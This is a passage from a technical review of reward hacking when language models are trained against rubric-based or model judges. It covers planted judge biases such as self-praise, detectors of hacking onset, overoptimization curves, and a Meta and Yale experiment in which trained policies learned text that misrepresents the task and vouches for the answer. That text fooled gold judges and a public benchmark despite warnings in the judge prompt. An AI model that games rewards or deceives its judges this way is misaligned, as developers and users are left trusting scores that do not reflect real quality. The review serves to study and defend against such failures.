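Answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect stayed about the same. The extra errors therefore seem to come more from the policy writing longer answers, which make more claims, than from it becoming less accurate. These answers can still be worse for a patient, because they contain more errors and the extra text makes those errors harder to notice.

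"Rubric-free" is a slightly misleading name for the second comparison. The team gave the judges a list of the five qualities in the table and told them to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. These instructions favour the original model on the points that the rubrics neglect. They are reasonable preferences for medical advice, but no patients or doctors compared the two models, so the size of the reversal depends partly on how the team defined quality.

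Training with a better judge made the drop in overall ratings smaller but did not eliminate it. The medical rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. The science rating fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

HealthBench scores can hide this problem because most of the benchmark's weight also goes to criteria that reward including something. The medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B raised its HealthBench score by nearly half, but the panel's overall rating of its answers to the benchmark's questions fell. RubricHub's high score is therefore weak evidence that dropping negative criteria was harmless. Dropping them made sense with a judge that applied them badly, but the remaining reward did little to encourage brief or careful answers.

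*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to limit exploitation by hiding about 30% or 50% of the criteria during training. All the attempts in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Without this change, the training judge's score kept rising after a stronger judge's score had peaked, and answers became repetitive and template-like. Hiding criteria reduced the problem for models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, without measurably reducing performance on the training domain. It doesn't make up for criteria that were never written, though, so a rubric that doesn't mention length would still need a criterion for it.

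### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026 by a team led from Tsinghua University, describes a testbed called CHERRL that plants one known bias. An ordinary judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second judge adds 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature:

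training reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself and a fixed three-part format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were warm closings on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced them there and so had little chance to learn from the bonus.

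The harm was clearest with self-praise. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, the model trained without a planted bias 47.4, and the self-praising model 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. The self-praising models ended up worse than they began, so they meet even Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition. The damage from training on VerInstruct didn't show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a language-model judge, where the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the one trained without a planted bias 8.5.

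The team defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. To explain why the onsets differed, they compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers over the first 60 steps. An odds ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally likely in both. The table also includes onset estimates from two detectors that had no information about the planted bias.

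| Planted feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset | RHDA's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | Missed |
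| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |

Hacking began late when the feature was more common in bad answers. Self-praise mostly appeared in failed answers at first, so learning to do the task well also discouraged it. This pattern comes from only six runs and may not hold generally. Still, short test runs may miss hacking, since a 40-step trial like those Corbitt uses would have ended before any of these hacks took hold.

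Features usually spread quickly once the policy had found them. The three-part format was the exception. Even when asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

RHDA, the team's detector, is a language-model agent that receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from a training run. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, measures how common the change is at several points, and narrows down the step where it began. The fixed monitor reads three answers, with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately. It missed three of the six hacks, and showing it the scores too didn't help.

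RHDA's errors total 120 steps over the six runs. Of these, 82 come from the format hack, which emerged so gradually that its onset is hard to define. The coding agent Claude Code was off by a total of 198 steps with the same model and data as RHDA, and by 274 with Claude Opus. The search procedure therefore seems to matter more than the model. An RHDA search cost about five cents.

The detector can find when a hack starts but misidentify what it is. A version of RHDA with a different model located the onset of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but described the hack as a formatting template. A developer who trusted that description would have changed the wrong part of the judge's instructions. All six runs contained a hack, so these results don't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a run without one. The planted features also leave obvious traces in an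 answer's wording or layout, unlike a plausible but false medical claim.

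## The Meta and Yale experiment: a trained model that deceives its judges

Scale AI's panel exposed its weak training judge by rejecting much of the credit the judge gave. But if a policy learns to produce outputs that fool both the training judge and the reference judge, both scores rise and the run looks successful. Researchers at Meta and Yale reported such a case in March 2026, using a design that goes back to a 2022 OpenAI experiment.

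### The rise and fall of the gold score

Having people rate a policy's outputs throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

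They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over the trained policy's answers y

Here π is the trained policy and π₀ the original one. If every answer that the trained policy writes has become 100 times as probable as before, the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

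R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early rise, and β sets how soon the proxy stops being useful. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and returns to zero when d is 12.2. For any positive values of the two constants, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Lowering β to 0.3 in this example raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to a distance of 10.3.

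Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because it would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. In their setup, a penalty on KL divergence stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the gold score the policy could reach at a given KL divergence.

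Later work extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model, they proved the bound

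gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of gold scores among possible answers, and p the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit, so a policy that moves further than its data can support gains nothing and risks overoptimization. Data also has sharply diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only about 10%. A formula of this shape fitted their experiments closely, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

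All of this work assumes that the gold scorer's scores are correct. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curve might not hold for models that could.

### One gold judge, two kinds of student

The Meta and Yale team used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores on a scale from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The team trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for matching its score.

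The team then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The judge saw the user's instruction and one output, with no reference answer. The human contribution to the score was a prompt with general rules, which ranked precise instruction-following above helpfulness, accuracy and other qualities.

Nearly every policy eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it, but the gold judge's scores were very different. The table also shows how well each training judge agreed with the gold judge beforehand, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

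| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores at once | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, scores at once, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Showed similar hacking |
| 4B, reasons first, imitated the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasons first, imitated the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasons first, no imitation | 85.1 | Stayed low despite high training scores |
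| 8B, reasons first, no imitation | 86.0 | Stayed low despite high training scores |

Agreement with the gold judge was a poor guide to what would happen in training. The judge with the highest agreement in the table still led to severe hacking. Two others had almost equal agreement, at 85.9 and 86.0, but opposite results.

Among the judges that scored immediately, larger ones allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but none prevented it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either at any of the four strengths tested, which matches the earlier result. Rubrics that the gold judge wrote for each instruction improved an untrained 14B judge from 41.7 to 60.9, but they added little once the judge was trained and did not stop the hacking.

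Reasoning helped only under certain conditions. Policies trained with an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned before scoring improved little under the gold judge. When the team trained 8B judges on shorter reasoning, averaging 43 tokens (words or word-pieces) per verdict, the policies hacked more than with judges that wrote about 200. Judges that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens produced the best results.

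From these scores alone, the advice to developers would be to copy a strong judge's reasoning into a smaller judge and train against that.

### What the high scores rewarded

The researchers then read about 100 outputs from the Llama policy. The model consistently relied on text that misrepresented the task to the grader and vouched for the answer, instead of doing what the user had asked. The gold judge gave such outputs high scores.

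Under the reasoning judges, the gold score, which was supposed to catch hacking, climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The team takes this as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. Corbitt's headline generator also had a sudden jump in reward, but that jump was in the training score.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark whose judge and source of prompts differ from those used in training. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared two answers instead of scoring one. The table gives each model's score against a fixed opponent, which was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts, which are mostly technical.

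| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that compares outputs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that scores one output | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

These figures include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the policy trained on comparisons reached 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of every other model listed. A reader of the leaderboard could easily have concluded that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote as well as the best commercial systems.

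That policy came from a smaller test of pairwise judging, in which an attempt's reward was the share of other attempts in its group that it beat. Training took roughly six times as long as with single scores. Switching to comparisons didn't remove the weakness. A judge that compared outputs without reasoning led to the usual collapse under the gold judge, while one that reasoned led to high scores and the same kind of deception.

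### A warning in the judge's instructions

The team had already added a defence to the judge's prompt after seeing manipulation in preliminary experiments. The prompt marked where the output began and ended, and included instructions to check for content designed to win a high score and to treat any output containing it as very poor.

After the main experiment, the Meta and Yale researchers changed the format, wording and structure of the gold judge's prompt, described the specific pattern they had found, and added more rules to the system prompt. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect the pattern, even though OpenAI had trained it to resist instructions hidden in the text it reads.

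The instructions covered the behaviour, but the judge could not apply them to outputs from a policy that had adapted to judges of this kind over hundreds of training steps. Corbitt's usual fix, changing the judge to penalise the specific hack, would work only if the judge could detect that hack.

### Why an exploit carries over

The policies never trained against gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1. They trained against a small imitation of the first, and what they learned worked on both.

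The experiment doesn't establish why, but a likely explanation is that imitation copies weaknesses along with strengths. A judge that scores without reasoning first makes many mistakes of its own, and the gold judge can detect when a policy exploits them. A judge that has learned the gold judge's reasoning makes fewer separate mistakes, so the errors that most increase the policy's reward are more likely to be ones the two judges share. A closer copy is therefore a better training judge, but the original becomes less useful as a check on it.

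An exploit may also transfer from one judge to another more easily than quality does. A small model may lack the knowledge and skill to write better answers to many kinds of request, but it needs only one pattern that it can attach to almost any answer to exploit a weakness in how judges read.

The transfer to GPT-4.1 is less surprising given that OpenAI made both that model and the gold judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer or family, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The transfer to Arena-Hard was strong for only one of the three policies, and those based on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did less well.

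Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested transfer between developers on school mathematics problems with known answers. A Qwen3-4B model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the answer key, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by not letting it reason at length before answering. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

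Other models then judged the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

These errors were ordinary-looking arithmetic mistakes, with no text aimed at the judge, so transfer doesn't depend on the kind of deception that the Meta and Yale team found. But the transfer was uneven. Llama's rate rose by only 9 points, compared with 26 for the policy's own judge.

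Requiring unanimous acceptance during training made the problem worse. When Zhou used the three-judge panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. True accuracy did not change. By learning to satisfy three judges at once, the policy seems to have found errors that convince judges in general.

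### How many opinions a panel contains

Judges share mistakes even when nobody has trained a policy against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

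n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6, and a panel of three, like Scale AI's, would be worth 1.7.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. A test on choosing the better of two answers gave a similar figure of 2.0 votes.

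Using a different type of judge may not make errors much more independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with commercial "decision models" and found that their errors were correlated too. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length.

Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence of quality, and it becomes weaker after training, because a policy trained to score well moves towards the errors that the judges share. Disagreement is more informative, because it means at least one judge is wrong.

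### Stronger judges and independent answers

A more capable judge limits the damage. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with GRPO, using judges that saw the problem and the model's solution but no answer key. The results below are for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which answered 33% of the test problems correctly before training.

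| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers and harmed the policy less. But even the best judge eventually accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and the policy was no more accurate than before. Across families, size alone is also a poor predictor of how well a judge performs, as the last three rows show.

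The accuracy figures show no clear early improvement like the one in Gao and colleagues' curve. The policy may be part of the reason, because training it on the answer key didn't produce a detectable gain either. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 percentage points from the answer key but showed no detectable gain from any judge. For that policy, Wang could attribute the lack of progress to the judged reward.

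Making the judge write down its own answer first helped much more in Zhou's experiment. When the prompt only told Qwen3-4B to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own final answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's solution throughout. Seeing a plausible solution had apparently biased the judge's own calculation towards it.

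In one version of the training reward, the judge first solved the problem without seeing the policy's solution, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy still didn't become more accurate, so a reward can resist exploitation without improving the policy. The method also requires a judge that can solve the task, and a task with an answer to compare against. On programming problems, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters became less reliable when it wrote its own solution first. The method doesn't suit essays or travel plans, which have no single answer for the judge to write down in advance.

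Debate may make judges harder to deceive on open-ended work. A second model argues against the answer, so the judge doesn't have to find every fault alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this helped a weaker judge stay robust as training went on. It also discusses a similar experiment in which answers became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

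### What a synthetic gold judge can measure

A gold judge makes it practical to repeat experiments with many training judges. It can expose errors that only the training judge makes, but it cannot measure errors that both make. Gao and colleagues noted a similar limit in their own design, which measures the difference between the proxy and the gold labels but not any difference between those labels and what people want.

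That second difference was decisive in the Meta and Yale experiment. The reasoning judges had solved the problem, according to the gold judge's scores. People found evidence against this by reading a sample of outputs, but the team did not report a systematic human rating of all the policies. The experiment therefore shows that high scores can come from deception, but not how much the same policies really improved, if at all. It also used a single gold judge, so it can't show how common such a strong shared weakness is.

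Corbitt's view that hacks are conspicuous holds here for a person who reads the outputs. A few minutes of reading would probably have revealed more than the gold judge and the public benchmark did.

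## How accurate a judge has to be: the HealthBench, PRBench and exact-oracle experiments

Every judge gives some wrong verdicts, and it is hard to know how many are too many for training. In September 2026, one team trained policies with twelve different judges and found that a cheap one did nearly as well as the best. Another team used scorers whose errors it could measure exactly, and some of them left the policy worse than before training. Differences in the kinds of errors explain much of this apparent conflict.

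### Twelve training judges

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used the medical questions in HealthBench and the legal and financial questions in PRBench, both of which have expert-written rubrics. All four authors work at Handshake AI, and Plesner is also at ETH Zurich. Handshake AI supplies training data to AI developers, so it may benefit if training on rubrics looks affordable.

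The team screened 52 models and chose 12 as training judges. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the medical questions, and only the largest on PRBench. Each judge received the conversation and up to three criteria at a time, and returned a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion.

Three reference judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the trained policies on held-out questions. Their verdicts were also the standard for measuring the training judges' accuracy. All three agreed on 81.5% of a sample of 454 criteria, so the standard is uncertain for the rest.

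The team measured agreement by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the criteria the training judge credited that the reference judge also credited, and recall is the share of the criteria the reference judge credited that the training judge also credited.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows results for seven of the judges on a mixture of hard and easier medical questions.

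| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | No completed run |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.33 | 0.29 |

GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference judges more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy it trained scored 0.37 and Grok's scored 0.46. Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open-weight model, trained a policy that scored 0.45. On the financial questions, the judge with the higher F1 again produced the weaker policy. GPT-OSS-120B had an F1 of 0.76 and Qwen3 Next 80B had 0.66, but their policies scored 0.38 and 0.45. The length limit may have contributed to this gap, since the share of answers cut off at the limit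 rose from 9% to 96% in the GPT-OSS-120B run.

One reason for such reversals is that F1 counts errors that don't affect GRPO, such as wrongly crediting the same criterion in all eight attempts at a question, but wrongly crediting it in only one attempt can change their ranking. F1 also doesn't account for the criteria's weights, and the team measured it on a fixed set of answers, not on the ones the policies later learned to write.

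Leaving out Qwen3 8B, the judges' agreement with the reference judges still accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of judge. The weakest judge, LFM2 24B, agreed with the reference judges on only about half of the criteria. The smallest policy collapsed when trained with this judge, and by step 49 its answers were about one token long.

Qwen3 8B's failure as a judge is harder to explain, and Plesner and colleagues could not identify the cause. When it judged a policy built from the same model, the policy's score fell from 0.33 to 0.11. Self-judging can't be the whole explanation, because policies of the other two sizes also collapsed under this judge. Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, so a developer who compared the two judges only by agreement could not have predicted the failure.

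### What the saving is measured against

Across the three subjects, Gemma 4 26B cost 98.8% less than the reference judges, and policies trained with it scored on average 0.010 lower than those trained with the best training judge. Grading a thousand medical answers cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. A training run of 100 steps requires about 96,000 grades, which at these rates would cost roughly $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Most of the saving comes from Gemma's lower price per token rather than from using fewer tokens.

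However, the saving is relative to the reference judges, while the score gap is relative to the best training judge. The team never trained a policy with a reference judge because it would have cost too much, so nobody knows whether one would have produced a better policy. They also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing which judges had worked. Training with the cheapest judge, GPT-OSS-20B, saved 99.7% but achieved only 46% of the available improvement on the mixed medical questions.

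The smaller policies did less well than the headline result suggests. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B improved from 0.08 to 0.21 on the hard medical questions, but fell from 0.29 to 0.26 on the mixture. Given how the team weighted the mixture, the policy's score on the easier questions must have fallen from about 0.42 to 0.29. By the same calculation, both smaller policies got worse on the easier questions under every judge. There were only 40 easier questions, but the consistent drop suggests that the training setup as a whole hurt performance on them, whichever judge was used.

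Each result also comes from essentially one training run, and the medical test had 140 questions, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence that one judge is better than another. The experiment supports the more limited conclusion that several inexpensive judges produced large gains in the biggest policy, and that agreement alone was not enough to identify those judges.

### A task with a computable true reward

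If a trained policy fools a reference judge, as happened in the Meta and Yale experiment, comparing judges with one another won't reveal it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task for which a program can compute the true reward.

The exact-oracle experiments use rulebooks that determine whether an AI agent may use a tool. Each rulebook allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, how the user logged in and whether the message contains credentials. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. The policy receives a request, the rulebook and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

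The program finds every minimal sufficient reason for the decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever values the other features take, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The true reward is an F1 score for the features the explanation cites, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason, and recall is the share of a single minimal reason that the explanation covers.

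Suppose that every feature of a request has two possible values, and that a rulebook blocks a request only if the user has not logged in and the message contains credentials. The table scores four explanations of a blocked request in three ways. The sufficiency score is the share of possible requests with the same values for the cited features that the rulebook would also block. The decision score depends only on whether the explanation states the right decision.

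| Explanation | True reward | Sufficiency score | Decision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the two relevant features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Cites one of the two | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Cites all ten features | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Cites one irrelevant feature | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1 |

Selection error is the share of output pairs in which a scorer gives the worse output the higher score, with a tie counted as half an error. It covers only pairs with different true rewards. The four explanations form six such pairs. The sufficiency score ranks four of them correctly, ties the accurate explanation with the one that cites everything, and scores the latter above the one that cites a single relevant feature. Its selection error is (0.5 + 1)/6 = 0.25. The decision score ties all six pairs, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as choosing at random. A scorer that halved every true reward would get nearly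 every score wrong but have a selection error of zero, because it would still rank every pair correctly.

Arunkumar and colleagues also record whether a scorer is optimistic, meaning its average score is higher than the average true reward. In the example, the sufficiency scorer is optimistic because its scores average 0.69, while the true rewards average 0.50.

### Padding, starvation, dilution and no harm

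The team first trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on example explanations, which brought its true reward to 0.731. They then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning for 150 steps, each copy with a different scorer. The program computed the true reward throughout but used it in training only for the exact scorer. Where a table cell has two figures, they come from runs with different random seeds.

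| Scorer | Selection error | Steps without a learning signal | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improved |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Decision only | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 | Starvation |
| Exact with 5% noise | 0.080 | 0 | 0.821 | Dilution |
| Exact with 15% noise | 0.192 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
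| Exact with 30% noise | 0.351 | 0 | 0.641 | Dilution |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
| Some features merged | 0.036 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 | No harm |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 | No harm |

Padding was the clearest case of reward hacking. In one of the sufficiency runs, the scorer's own measure ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite more features, because citing nearly all of them is always enough to determine the decision. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered. The explanations also became shorter, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the padding.

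Starvation occurred when the scorer checked only the decision. Nearly every attempt got the decision right, so in most groups all the attempts received the same score, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Random noise caused the dilution by making the scorer miss a cited feature or count an uncited one with a fixed probability. At 5% noise the policy still improved, but at 15% and 30% it ended below its starting point. With ten features and 15% noise, the scorer gets at least one feature wrong in 80% of attempts. Noise also lowers the scores of good explanations more than those of bad ones. In the four-explanation example, 15% noise lowers the average score of the accurate explanation from 1.00 to about 0.70, while that of the explanation citing every feature falls only from 0.33 to 0.32.

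The harmless scorers could still give scores far from the true reward. In the first run, the scorer with one rule missing gave a final training score of 0.619, when the true reward was 0.875. It still ranked most explanations correctly, which is most of what GRPO-style training needs.

The language-model judge in this group, Claude Haiku, only listed the features each explanation cited, and ordinary code did the rest of the scoring. It was used in a single training run. The result suggests that a language model can safely extract facts for a reliable formula, but it doesn't test a judge that rates answers itself.

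### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to the 13 runs with imperfect scorers:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Damage is the true reward lost compared with exact training, s is the selection error, and u is the share of steps with a learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic scorers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, which gives a predicted damage of 0.21, compared with an actual damage of 0.20.

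The team describes optimistic scorers as 2.3 times as damaging, but that figure depends on the adjustment for u. The sufficiency scorer and the 15% noise had similar selection errors and did similar total damage (0.20 to 0.23 and 0.19 to 0.22, respectively), but the optimistic scorer did its damage in about half as many effective steps.

The team then rewrote the training software and repeated the experiment in eight configurations, with Qwen3-4B and with Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency scorer reduced the true reward in all ten repeat runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. In these repeats, the optimistic scorers did more damage than noise even without the adjustment. In the first repeat grid, the sufficiency scorer lowered the true reward by 0.084, while the three levels of noise lowered it by 0.024, 0.018 and 0.071.

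The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency scorer had reduced performance by about 0.22 in the original experiment but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in the repeats. Tests of the obvious causes, such as numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, didn't explain the difference. The values of β also changed, to 0.565 and 0.175. The formula therefore cannot predict how much damage a new scorer will do, though the order of the outcomes was fairly stable.

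The team also tried training on 14 real, public rulebooks. Most decisions under these rulebooks depended on only one or two features, and the untrained model already explained them well. Even training with the exact oracle had no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and no scorer did measurable damage.

### A judge also has to separate the attempts

Even an accurate judge can give a policy too little signal to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, from its variance over the policy's own outputs. A reward that scores four likely answers 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 may rank them perfectly, but its variance over them is tiny.

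They proved that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The same reward can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, because the two policies produce different answers, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

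In one experiment, Razin and colleagues treated a large reward model as the true reward and compressed its scores without changing their order. The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. It improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than a reward that ranked just 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the data, some inaccurate rewards worked better than the true reward. In longer training, progress with the inaccurate rewards stopped sooner and sometimes reversed, so accuracy matters more the longer a policy trains.

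The main experiments used a training method that subtracts an average from each score but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, which spreads closely spaced scores out again, so they are less of a problem under GRPO if they are exact. They are still a serious problem if the judge is noisy, as ArenaRL found, and division can't help when scores are identical.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens using the tie rate, the share of pairs of attempts in a group that have the same score. If six of eight attempts score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 53.6%. The group still provides a signal, but it doesn't distinguish between the six highest-scoring attempts.

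The team, at ShanghaiTech University and the Chinese AI institute BIGAI, compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings, and policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, these policies scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts. Most gains were small, such as from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench.

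Asking the judge to assess all criteria in one call saved money but usually increased ties. For one policy on science questions, the tie rate rose from 26% to 64%, and the share of groups with no signal rose from 3% to 34%. The policy's score fell only from 0.516 to 0.494 on one test and from 0.558 to 0.547 on the other. In a medical setting, 69% of pairs were tied when the judge gave verdicts without explanations, compared with 35% when it explained them first, but the two policies scored the same on HealthBench. Ties waste computing time, but these results suggest that a policy can often learn enough from the groups that still provide a signal.

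Judges sometimes give tied scores to outputs that differ in quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) compared a judge with an exact measure of how well a model had reproduced a table. On two datasets, the judge gave equal scores to 42% and 24% of the pairs whose exact scores clearly differed. Using the judge to pick the best of eight attempts was not detectably better than picking at random.

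### Random and consistent errors

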